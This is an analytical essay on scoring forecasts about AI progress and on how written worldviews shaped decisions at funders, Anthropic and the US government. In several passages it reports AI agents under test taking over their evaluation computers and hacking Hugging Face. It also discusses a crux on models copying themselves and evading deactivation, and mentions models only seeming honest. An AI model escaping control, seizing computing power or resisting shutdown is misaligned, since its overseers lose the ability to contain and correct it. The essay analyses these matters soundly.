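Christiano and Yudkowsky gave different probabilities for the same event, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* after their discussions in 2021. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. If we take Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16/0.08, or 2, in his favour if an AI won gold, and 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour if none did. The difference in size is fair because, by Christiano's forecast, the outcome that favoured him was more than eleven times as likely as the one that favoured Yudkowsky.

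In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as human contestants do, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The deadline caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had at one point written "by the end of 2025". Christiano explained on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had been predicting a gold by an AI built before the contest. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

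A reader who had trusted the two equally might now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano first suggested this, but then moved it to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much. Neither of them had thought about the question for more than a few hours, and Christiano had never worked in the field. One reader thought 1.05 was a more sensible factor than 2. A juror for another mathematics competition pointed out that a program specialised in geometry and a few other types of problem might win gold without much general ability. That worry doesn't seem to apply to OpenAI's model, which the company said didn't rely on a narrow method.

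Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his views. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff (very sudden progress) from 30% to 50%. Each change would roughly double the odds. But he thought the result would be weak evidence about his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, over whether progress is smooth in areas where many people invest heavily. Few people had invested in proving theorems by computer, so there was hardly any existing trend to break.

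Yudkowsky had suggested questions closer to that disagreement, such as whether the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ends. He thought this was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended. The questions that best separated their views would therefore resolve too late to be useful.

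Christiano has since changed his forecasts by much more than an olympiad result could justify. In November 2026 he said there was a reasonable chance that developers would build AI much better than people at almost everything within a year. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016. If so, Christiano was wrong about the timing but kept much of his worldview. When the market resolved, one reader had lost track of which worldviews had produced the original disagreement.

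### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also had a question about the olympiad. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts. Four of those 38 were about AI: the olympiad question and three on benchmarks that test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. For the benchmarks, the probabilities are those that forecasters assigned to the scores AI achieved.

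| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four outcomes surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. The outcomes clearly aren't independent, since better language models improved all four results. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 in favour of the experts. If they count as one event, a rough figure is the experts' average probability (24.6%) divided by the superforecasters' (9.7%), or about 2.5. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer 2.5.

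The same comparison on climate technology favours the superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Someone who trusted the experts on AI because of the benchmark results would need a reason to think they understood AI better, rather than being more optimistic about technology in general.

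Across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the extended trend, so over these three years the forecasters' worldviews mostly didn't give them the advantage over simple extrapolation that a worldview should.

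The Forecasting Research Institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had been resolved and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and views on each risk were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because luck can hide a real relationship with so few questions, and most of them had nothing to do with AI. Still, short-term accuracy in the tournament does not currently support either the worried or the unworried participants' views on extinction.

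### Grading two scenarios

A scenario is harder to score than a set of forecasts because it describes one course of events without giving probabilities. Readers usually count how many of its statements came true or measure how far events lag behind its timeline.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) counts the statements in Kokotajlo's 2021 story. The grader found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. (The figures below come from adding up the yearly results, since the published totals contain an arithmetic mistake.)

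| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect of a story in which each year builds on the last. One of the best predictions was a close estimate of the computation used in the largest training run of 2024, made before ChatGPT existed. One of the worst was that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users. The grader thought the technical predictions had held up better than the social ones and had, if anything, underestimated what AI could do.

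These results can't be turned into odds without knowing what a rival worldview would have predicted. The grader partly addressed this by scoring each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. A correct prediction at level 1 doesn't favour any worldview, because everyone would have made it. But difficulty is the grader's guess, made years later, about what people believed in 2021, and hindsight tends to make a correct prediction look easy. A better comparison would be another story written in 2021 by someone who disagreed, which Kokotajlo had asked his critics for.

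The AI Futures Project measures AI 2027 by its pace. If some quantity takes twelve months to reach a level that it reaches in six months in the scenario, its pace is 50%. There have been four main checks since publication in April 2025:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | about one month behind |
| February 2026 | about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| August 2026 | 70–90% of its pace |
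| November 2026 | AI's acceleration of AI research five months ahead |

The first check of the scenario, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was written by an outsider and found that nearly everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September. It called the predictions substantially vindicated but noted that they were the easiest to verify. The one-month delay was also large relative to the period covered, because events that should have taken about five months had taken six.

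*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. The team predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, by contrast, was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives an overall figure of 75%, but the team averaged by category because it considers computing power less important. This choice lowered its score, which is some reassurance about its motives.

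The worst result, a pace of 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the team explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, not because growth since then had been so slow.

In August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall figure to 70–90% and dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It acknowledges that two plot events due by mid-2026, the merger of China's AI projects and tighter security at the leading American company, do not seem to have happened. The largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public considers AI, though the team wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. The scenario has therefore predicted the growth of AI better than the responses of people and governments,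 which were also the weaker part of "What 2026 Looks Like". Those responses matter a great deal to the argument of AI 2027, because in the scenario the race with China makes AI development hard to stop.

The latest update reversed the worst result. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow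 down.

In nine months, the team's measure of how much AI helps AI research went from further behind the AI 2027 scenario than any of its other measures to well ahead of it. Some of that change may be real, but AI's effect on research is very hard to measure. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3. This measure matters more than the others because it comes closest to measuring the mechanism that sets AI 2027 apart from its rivals.

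Naam reads the evidence differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own employees' work. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would suggest. Naam thinks tests with clear right answers leave out the messiness of real work, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about benchmarks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the team's update but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people had failed to update on what the companies had been saying for months. METR and Naam could both be right, since a company might progress faster overall while its AI systems still failed at many long tasks.

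The most serious problem with self-grading, more than dishonesty, is that the team decides which statements count as predictions, what would make them correct and how to combine the results, often after seeing what happened. For example, the scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the team now puts the real lead at zero to two months. One reader asked how the team could grade this prediction without saying which company it thought was ahead. The grader of "What 2026 Looks Like" was an outsider but changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. That grader also tried grading with an AI model, whose correctness scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model also graded a prediction about 2030, which could not yet be checked.

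A simpler precaution is to state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so that readers can hold the grader to it later. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, does this for every verdict. It judges three of the essay's major predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that openly released models would fall behind.

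### A panel that keeps forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025. FRI recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and asks them for forecasts roughly every month. The repeated forecasts can show who changed their mind and when, which a single tournament can't.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's early forecasts with what had happened by autumn 2026. Benjamin Todd is a member of the panel, and the forecasts for the first two questions below are his own, which were higher than most.

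| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
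| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd chose these questions, and he has argued since early 2025 that AGI may come by 2030, so the selection may favour fast progress. Results were mixed in a separate survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

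Still, the misses on mathematics and programming are too large to explain by selection. But they aren't independent. Todd says he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. One wrong guess about the trend can account for several of the misses. If a worldview gave the faster trend a 60% chance and its rival gave it 20%, all these benchmark results together should shift the odds toward the first worldview by a factor of only about 3.

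These results also count mainly against people who expected AI's abilities to stall. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. Both AI 2027 and Narayanan and Kapoor's view are so far consistent with AI's abilities improving without large economic effects, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 for most of these results.

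Revenue might be an exception. In September 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, whereas AI 2027 projected $38 billion for the largest company. If firms are adopting AI that quickly, the slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor expect looks less likely. But they didn't say what rate of adoption would count against their view, so nobody can say how likely the result was under it. They could reply that companies often spend heavily on a technology for years before it changes how they work, as factories did with electricity.

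### The crux on dangerous abilities

The best shared crux in FRI's 2023 study has four years left before its deadline at the end of 2030. It resolves as yes only if METR or a similar group concludes by then that leading models can devise ways to do all three of these things outside a controlled environment: copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. An alarming incident alone is not enough.

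Events in 2026 have made a yes look more likely. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discusses an incident in which AI agents being tested by OpenAI took over the computers running their evaluation and hacked the company Hugging Face. He argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or try to take complete control. The incident is fairly direct evidence that AI agents can escape a controlled environment and seize computing power, but much weaker evidence that copies of a model could keep running for months while people tried to shut them down. Tests showing that AI can complete longer tasks are also relevant, because all three abilities probably require long stretches of independent work. However, a model can be good at long programming tasks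 and still be bad at hiding.

Blake and Yael, the study's median pair, put the chance of a yes at 15% and 31.5% respectively. A yes would therefore favour Yael by a likelihood ratio of 2.1, and a no would favour Blake by about 1.2. An onlooker who sees a yes should trust Yael's picture of AI somewhat more, even though that result would leave the two further apart about existential catastrophe. Blake could admit that Yael had forecast these abilities better and keep almost the same estimate of the risk.

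The study's concerned participants would have learned most from seeing alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk. If Christiano's view is representative, those researchers are not about to do so. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if developers went as fast as they could.

The 2022 tournament also has questions due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. A yes would be stronger evidence than the olympiad and the three benchmarks together, if those count as one event. Bostrom may define AGI differently from the forecasters.

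### Claims that nobody can score yet

Claims about alignment are the hardest to score. In AI 2027, researchers in late 2025 can't tell whether a model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade whether a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong, but hoped that examining models' internals would eventually provide a measure. Until such a measure exists, a scenario can score well on revenue and benchmarks even though the claim its authors care about most hasn't been tested.

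The scenario also predicted that in 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those in which a chatbot told a user to die. A footnote excluded behaviour that users had deliberately encouraged. Then the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts and partly on its own. Although the prediction was more careful than most, it was not precise enough for the team to say how far this incident counted against it.

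Some events also take years to confirm. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. OpenAI says one of its models did so in September 2026, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Anyone who scores the forecast now relies on the company's claim.

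A forecast can be badly wrong even when most of its parts are accurate. According to a review by Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But it assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. Someone who had checked only spending and hardware would have had good reason to trust the model's misleading date.

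This problem is worse for claims about later decades, because they depend on steps that nobody has observed. Both groups in FRI's 2023 study expected powerful AI by 2100, so its arrival would hardly favour either. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty in 2021. They looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, so that Yudkowsky would also risk being badly wrong, but they found no clean disagreement of this kind that would be settled, as Christiano put it, "before the end of days".

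## How written worldviews have entered decisions

Funders, companies and governments can't wait until 2030 to learn whose forecasts were right, so a written worldview may influence a decision long before anyone can test it. Evidence of that influence is strong if the decision-maker names the document, the decision changed after they read it, and no other cause explains the change equally well. It is moderate if only the first two conditions hold, and weak if the decision merely resembles something in the document.

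The third condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what the person would have decided without the document. Two things help: knowing what the person thought beforehand, and knowing whether the decision includes a detail that is hard to find elsewhere. One case from outside AI comes close to meeting the standard. Muehlhauser has written that a long report on animal welfare strategy helped Open Philanthropy decide to extend its grants to fish welfare. He names both the report and the change, and few funders would have got the idea of funding fish welfare from the news.

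### A funder and its own reports

The evidence that Open Philanthropy's reports on AI influenced its decisions is weaker. The funder had made AI risk a priority by 2016 and committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, before Cotra's report on timelines came out in 2020 and Carlsmith's on risk in 2021. The reports therefore can't be why it first prioritized AI risk, though they might be why it continued to. Karnofsky cited several of them when he published his own forecasts in 2021. But he had already put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more in 2016, and his 2021 figure was more than 10%, so the reports probably did more to help him defend his estimate than to change it.

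The reports also didn't settle what to fund. After they were published, Muehlhauser still thought it was very hard to tell which intermediate goals would reduce the risk from AI and which would increase it. A funder that doubles its estimate of the risk has a reason to spend more, but the estimate doesn't help it decide whether to spend the money on a treaty or on tests of new models. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both later went to work at Anthropic, so if the company now shares some of the funder's views, it could have picked up those views from the two of them rather than from the reports.

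Karnofsky also had to decide how much AI funding to provide when the same money could buy malaria nets or better lives for chickens. In a 2016 essay, he proposed "worldview diversification", in which the funder puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible enough, rather than backing only the most convincing one. By a worldview he meant a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, for example that animals' suffering matters about as much as people's, or that future generations matter most.

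In an invented example, a funder has $100 million to split between AI safety and malaria. It gives a 20% chance to a worldview on which a dollar for AI safety does 100 times as much good as a dollar for malaria, and an 80% chance to one on which AI safety spending does no good. The expected value of a dollar for AI safety is then 0.2 × 100, or 20 times that of a dollar for malaria. Maximizing expected value sends all the money to AI safety, even though the funder thinks it is probably useless. If returns diminish so that each doubling of a cause's budget adds the same amount of good, the best split is 20 to 1, which leaves malaria with about $5 million. If the funder instead divided the money in proportion to how likely it thinks each worldview is, malaria would get $80 million.

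Most of the difference between $5 million and $80 million must therefore come from something other than diminishing returns. One of Karnofsky's reasons is a kind of fairness, in that people with different worldviews might agree in advance to share the money if none of them knew who would control it. He also argued that a funder working in several fields learns about all of them, so it can change course more easily and give useful advice to more donors.

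The method's results depend on how the funder counts worldviews. If a funder gives equal shares to global health, animal welfare and AI safety, AI safety gets a third. If someone then persuades it that "AI soon" and "AI later" are separate worldviews, AI safety gets half. The method also suits disputes about values better than disputes about AI. No experiment will show how much a chicken matters, but events should eventually show whether AI transforms the economy in five years or fifty, and a funder should move its money as that evidence arrives.

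The essay is moderate evidence of influence. Its author ran the grants, and in 2018 he expected more than half of the funder's capital to go towards improving the long-term future, with the rest spread over other causes. But the funder was supporting several unrelated causes before he wrote the essay, so he may have been explaining a practice more than starting one.

### Anthropic's plan for three cases

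Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be, and its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes plans for three cases. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible, but a lot of scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can make far more capable systems safe, and the company's job is to gather evidence of this and persuade the world not to build them. Anthropic planned research that would help in more than one case, and said it should act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

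Its conduct since then best fits the intermediate case. It trains increasingly capable models, studies how they fail and publishes reports on their risks. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, the company disclosed in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power it uses for research and development had recently gone to safety work. That sounds low for a company that can't rule out the pessimistic case, but computing power is a poor measure of effort because some safety research needs more thought than computation.

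Anthropic's conduct has moved away from its 2023 plan on how fast to advance AI capabilities. In 2023 the company said it had kept the first version of Claude for safety research in 2022 instead of releasing it, and did not want to accelerate progress in capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic's strategy works better if the company leads, while accepting that leading also speeds up the field. Anthropic had also argued in 2023 that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, so the change isn't a clear breach of the plan.

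It is less clear what would move Anthropic from one case to the next, because it set no threshold for concluding that it was in the pessimistic case. Amodei says he believes people can build AI safely and that the company would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he holds this belief or why he would notice in time if he were wrong. The doubt is reasonable, since Amodei wrote in September that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. Almost anything Anthropic does short of stopping would fit its plan, so the fact that its actions fit the plan is weak evidence that the plan guides them.

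### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Two events changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. People had been writing about AI that improves AI for decades, but by his own account he changed his position after he saw it begin.

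He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Only the first was a unilateral commitment. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had agreed to let others watch it, not to slow down, and that every step involving a slowdown depended on somebody else.

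That description was fair in September, but Anthropic has since gone further. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported the arrangement with the evaluators in October, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported the other measures at the end of November.

| What Amodei called for | What Anthropic has done |
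|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve later ones | adopted a wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen |
| Slower progress, so that safety work can keep up | put off the main training of its next model from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models |

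The difference between a 14-day wait and a 60-day wait matters. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days. With no wait, each model spends 90 days helping to build its successors before a better one replaces it. A 14-day wait leaves 76 of those days, a 60-day wait leaves 30, and a 90-day wait leaves none. Older models would keep helping during the wait, so even a 90-day wait would only slow the loop.

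The evaluators' terms are stronger than usual. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can remove only information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. But employees may not discuss some topics with the evaluators, including the architecture of the company's models. Zvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to protect.

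METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed was awkward for Amodei. METR did much of the work before the new measures began, so the estimate doesn't show that they have failed. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), one of Anthropic's co-founders said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators and had started earlier in the year. He also accepted that the company's many redactions make the work harder for others to check.

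The essay perhaps caused little of this at Anthropic. The company had been building a three-tier system of outside evaluators since 2025, and METR had reviewed several of its risk reports before getting the wider access. The essay's author also runs the company, so he may have been announcing decisions he and his colleagues had already made. Publishing them at least made them harder to drop quietly.

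OpenAI is a better test, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no part in writing the essay. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman responded the same day, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promising that OpenAI would have them too. The evidence that the essay prompted this one pledge is strong, because Altman named the proposal, made the promise within hours, and is unlikely to have come up with such a distinctive idea separately that day.

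The evidence is much weaker for slowing down in general. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, and OpenAI had its own reasons after the attack on Hugging Face. Elon Musk said that Amodei was right, but he endorsed something different from what Amodei had asked for. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

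Amodei also sees a similar approach in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and several AI companies reached later in September. The only evidence that his essay influenced the accord is this resemblance, which he points out himself. Trump had criticised the idea of a slowdown, so if the essay influenced him at all, he adopted its ideas on inspection but not on speed.

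### Readers in government

Vice President JD Vance has read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Few scenarios are known to have had such a senior reader. This meets half of the first condition, and meeting the other half would require him to connect the scenario with something he decided.

In a 2025 New York Times interview, Vice President JD Vance discussed whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Wiaterek quotes his answer in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* Vance worried that China might not pause too, and that Americans would then find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. He also hoped that the Pope would provide moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government was not equipped to provide.

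People who wanted a pause read this answer in opposite ways. One argued online that if AI 2027 was supposed to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had failed completely, because a politician who has to choose between pausing and beating China will never pause. Another replied that officials in Washington had seen new technologies in terms of competition with China for over a decade, so it was a considerable achievement that Vance had not dismissed the idea. The second reader's method is better, because judging influence requires comparing what a person thinks with what they would otherwise have thought. But neither reader knew what Vance had thought of a pause before he read the scenario.

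A White House briefing is a more obvious cause of his later actions than AI 2027. In April 2026, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that he was alarmed by models that can find software vulnerabilities on their own. Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that the briefing, which covered the new models, had contributed to his concern, and that officials then began to consider an executive order creating formal oversight of the most advanced ones. The briefing came shortly before the change, while AI 2027 had been out for a year. He also described cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which are not the scenario's main subject. Reading the scenario may have made him more receptive to the briefing, but the evidence for that is weak. In October, Trump named him to a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, 2026, *Trump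 announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so he may yet make a decision that can be linked to AI 2027.

By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) made a clear proposal but named no intended reader. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would take charge of AGI through something like the Manhattan Project, and he argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China. Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

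The resemblance is close, because the commission shared Aschenbrenner's goal as well as his analogy. But Americans often invoke the Manhattan Project when they want a huge government effort in science. Trump did so in November 2025 for the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up scientific research with AI and is not a plan to nationalise AGI. The commission's job also includes looking for threats from China, so it could have reached the recommendation without the essay. The evidence that the essay influenced it remains weak unless a commissioner or staff member credits the essay. The essay can't be the original cause of export controls on advanced chips, another policy that Aschenbrenner's readers tend to support, because the government introduced them in October 2022, before the essay was published.

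Role-play exercises ought to be easier to assess, because an organiser can ask officials before the game what they would do, then ask again six months later. But the organisers of Intelligence Rising have mostly described what players did and learned during the games, and players may be unable to change anything when they return to work. The clearest reported case of a scenario changing anyone's plans involves its own writers. The AI Futures Project changed its policy priorities after finding that its scenario depended on verification technology that did not exist. This case meets all three conditions, though the decision-maker was a small non-profit.

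### Harms and the authors' replies

If write-ups like these can influence decisions, they can also make them worse. One fear is that a vivid document fixes attention on a single future. AI 2027 provides some evidence of this. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to it "to prevent misunderstandings" about the date, which suggests that readers had been treating the title as a date.

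The team replies that it described one of many possible futures and aimed for accuracy, not persuasion. It also encouraged people to argue against the scenario and planned to award thousands of dollars for the best alternatives. Inviting alternatives is a good policy, but they help only if the same people read them, and a vice president who has read one long scenario may not read another. However, Vance's alarm in 2026 was about hospitals and water plants, which suggests that at least one prominent reader still paid some attention to other dangers.

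A second fear is that a story about a race encourages people to race. Vance's answer about China shows how this might work, since someone who believes the other side will never stop has little reason to stop first. Wiaterek argues that the story of a race between the United States and China has played a significant role in justifying faster development and weaker oversight. AI 2027 may have reinforced the idea of a race, but it can't have started it, because Wiaterek dates the recent surge in such talk to the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 more than two months earlier, and the commission had called for its race to AGI before that.

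*AI 2027* also depicts the race ending in disaster, and its team published a plan in 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. But readers may not draw the intended lesson. An official could accept the scenario's account of how close China is and conclude that the United States should hurry. The charge of encouraging a race fits *Situational Awareness* better, because Aschenbrenner recommended staying ahead.

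Critics bring a similar charge against Amodei. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an essay Amodei published in January 2026, Zvi complains that Amodei essentially affirms his commitment to racing and describes the situation in aggressively adversarial terms. Amodei answers that "Race to the Top" means a company can show that responsible practices are possible and make rivals copy them, not that it should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it.

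That mechanism is plausible, and Altman's pledge on evaluators is a good example. But it doesn't answer the objection, because rivals can copy a company's speed as well as its safety practices. Zvi argues that Anthropic induces races on both speed and safety, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate. Whether the tradeoff is bad depends on how hard alignment is, a question *Core Views* left open.

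The third fear is that a community stops testing a worldview once most of its members share it. *On different worldviews*, by a writer who leans towards "AI as Normal Technology", argues that worldviews shape research agendas. It cites the topics on which Open Philanthropy and the British government's AI Security Institute have invited proposals, many of which concern how to stop a superintelligent AI from going rogue. Researchers who want grants will study what the funders ask about, and after some years there will be much more literature on rogue AI than on whether the premise is right.

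There is also evidence on the other side. The same writer discloses having received a similar grant, so preferring the rival worldview evidently didn't rule out funding. Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 essay contest and for FRI's adversarial collaboration. Funders who wanted to protect their beliefs could have done so for less money. But paying for criticism is easier than acting on it, and there is no public sign that the winning essays changed the funder's plans much.

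An online discussion about hiring at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows how a worldview can unintentionally narrow a field. One participant worried that common AI safety terms, such as "alignment" and "an AI", may contain assumptions that the group's work should not always rely on. The same person guessed that projects based on the belief that AI won't change the world much would be out of scope, but added that if that belief were true, the group should want to arrive at it. Another participant disagreed, and thought there could be a place for someone who wanted to write up the case that AI won't change much and answer objections to it.

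Both wanted the group to be able to discover that it was wrong. But an organisation set up to prepare for a transformation will mostly attract people who expect one, and visitors who don't will have less say over what it studies. A funder can partly remedy this through worldview diversification, by reserving some of its budget for researchers who start from the rival view. Those researchers would need enough time and money to develop their own questions, and the funder would have to avoid judging their proposals by how much they would help if superintelligence were five years away.
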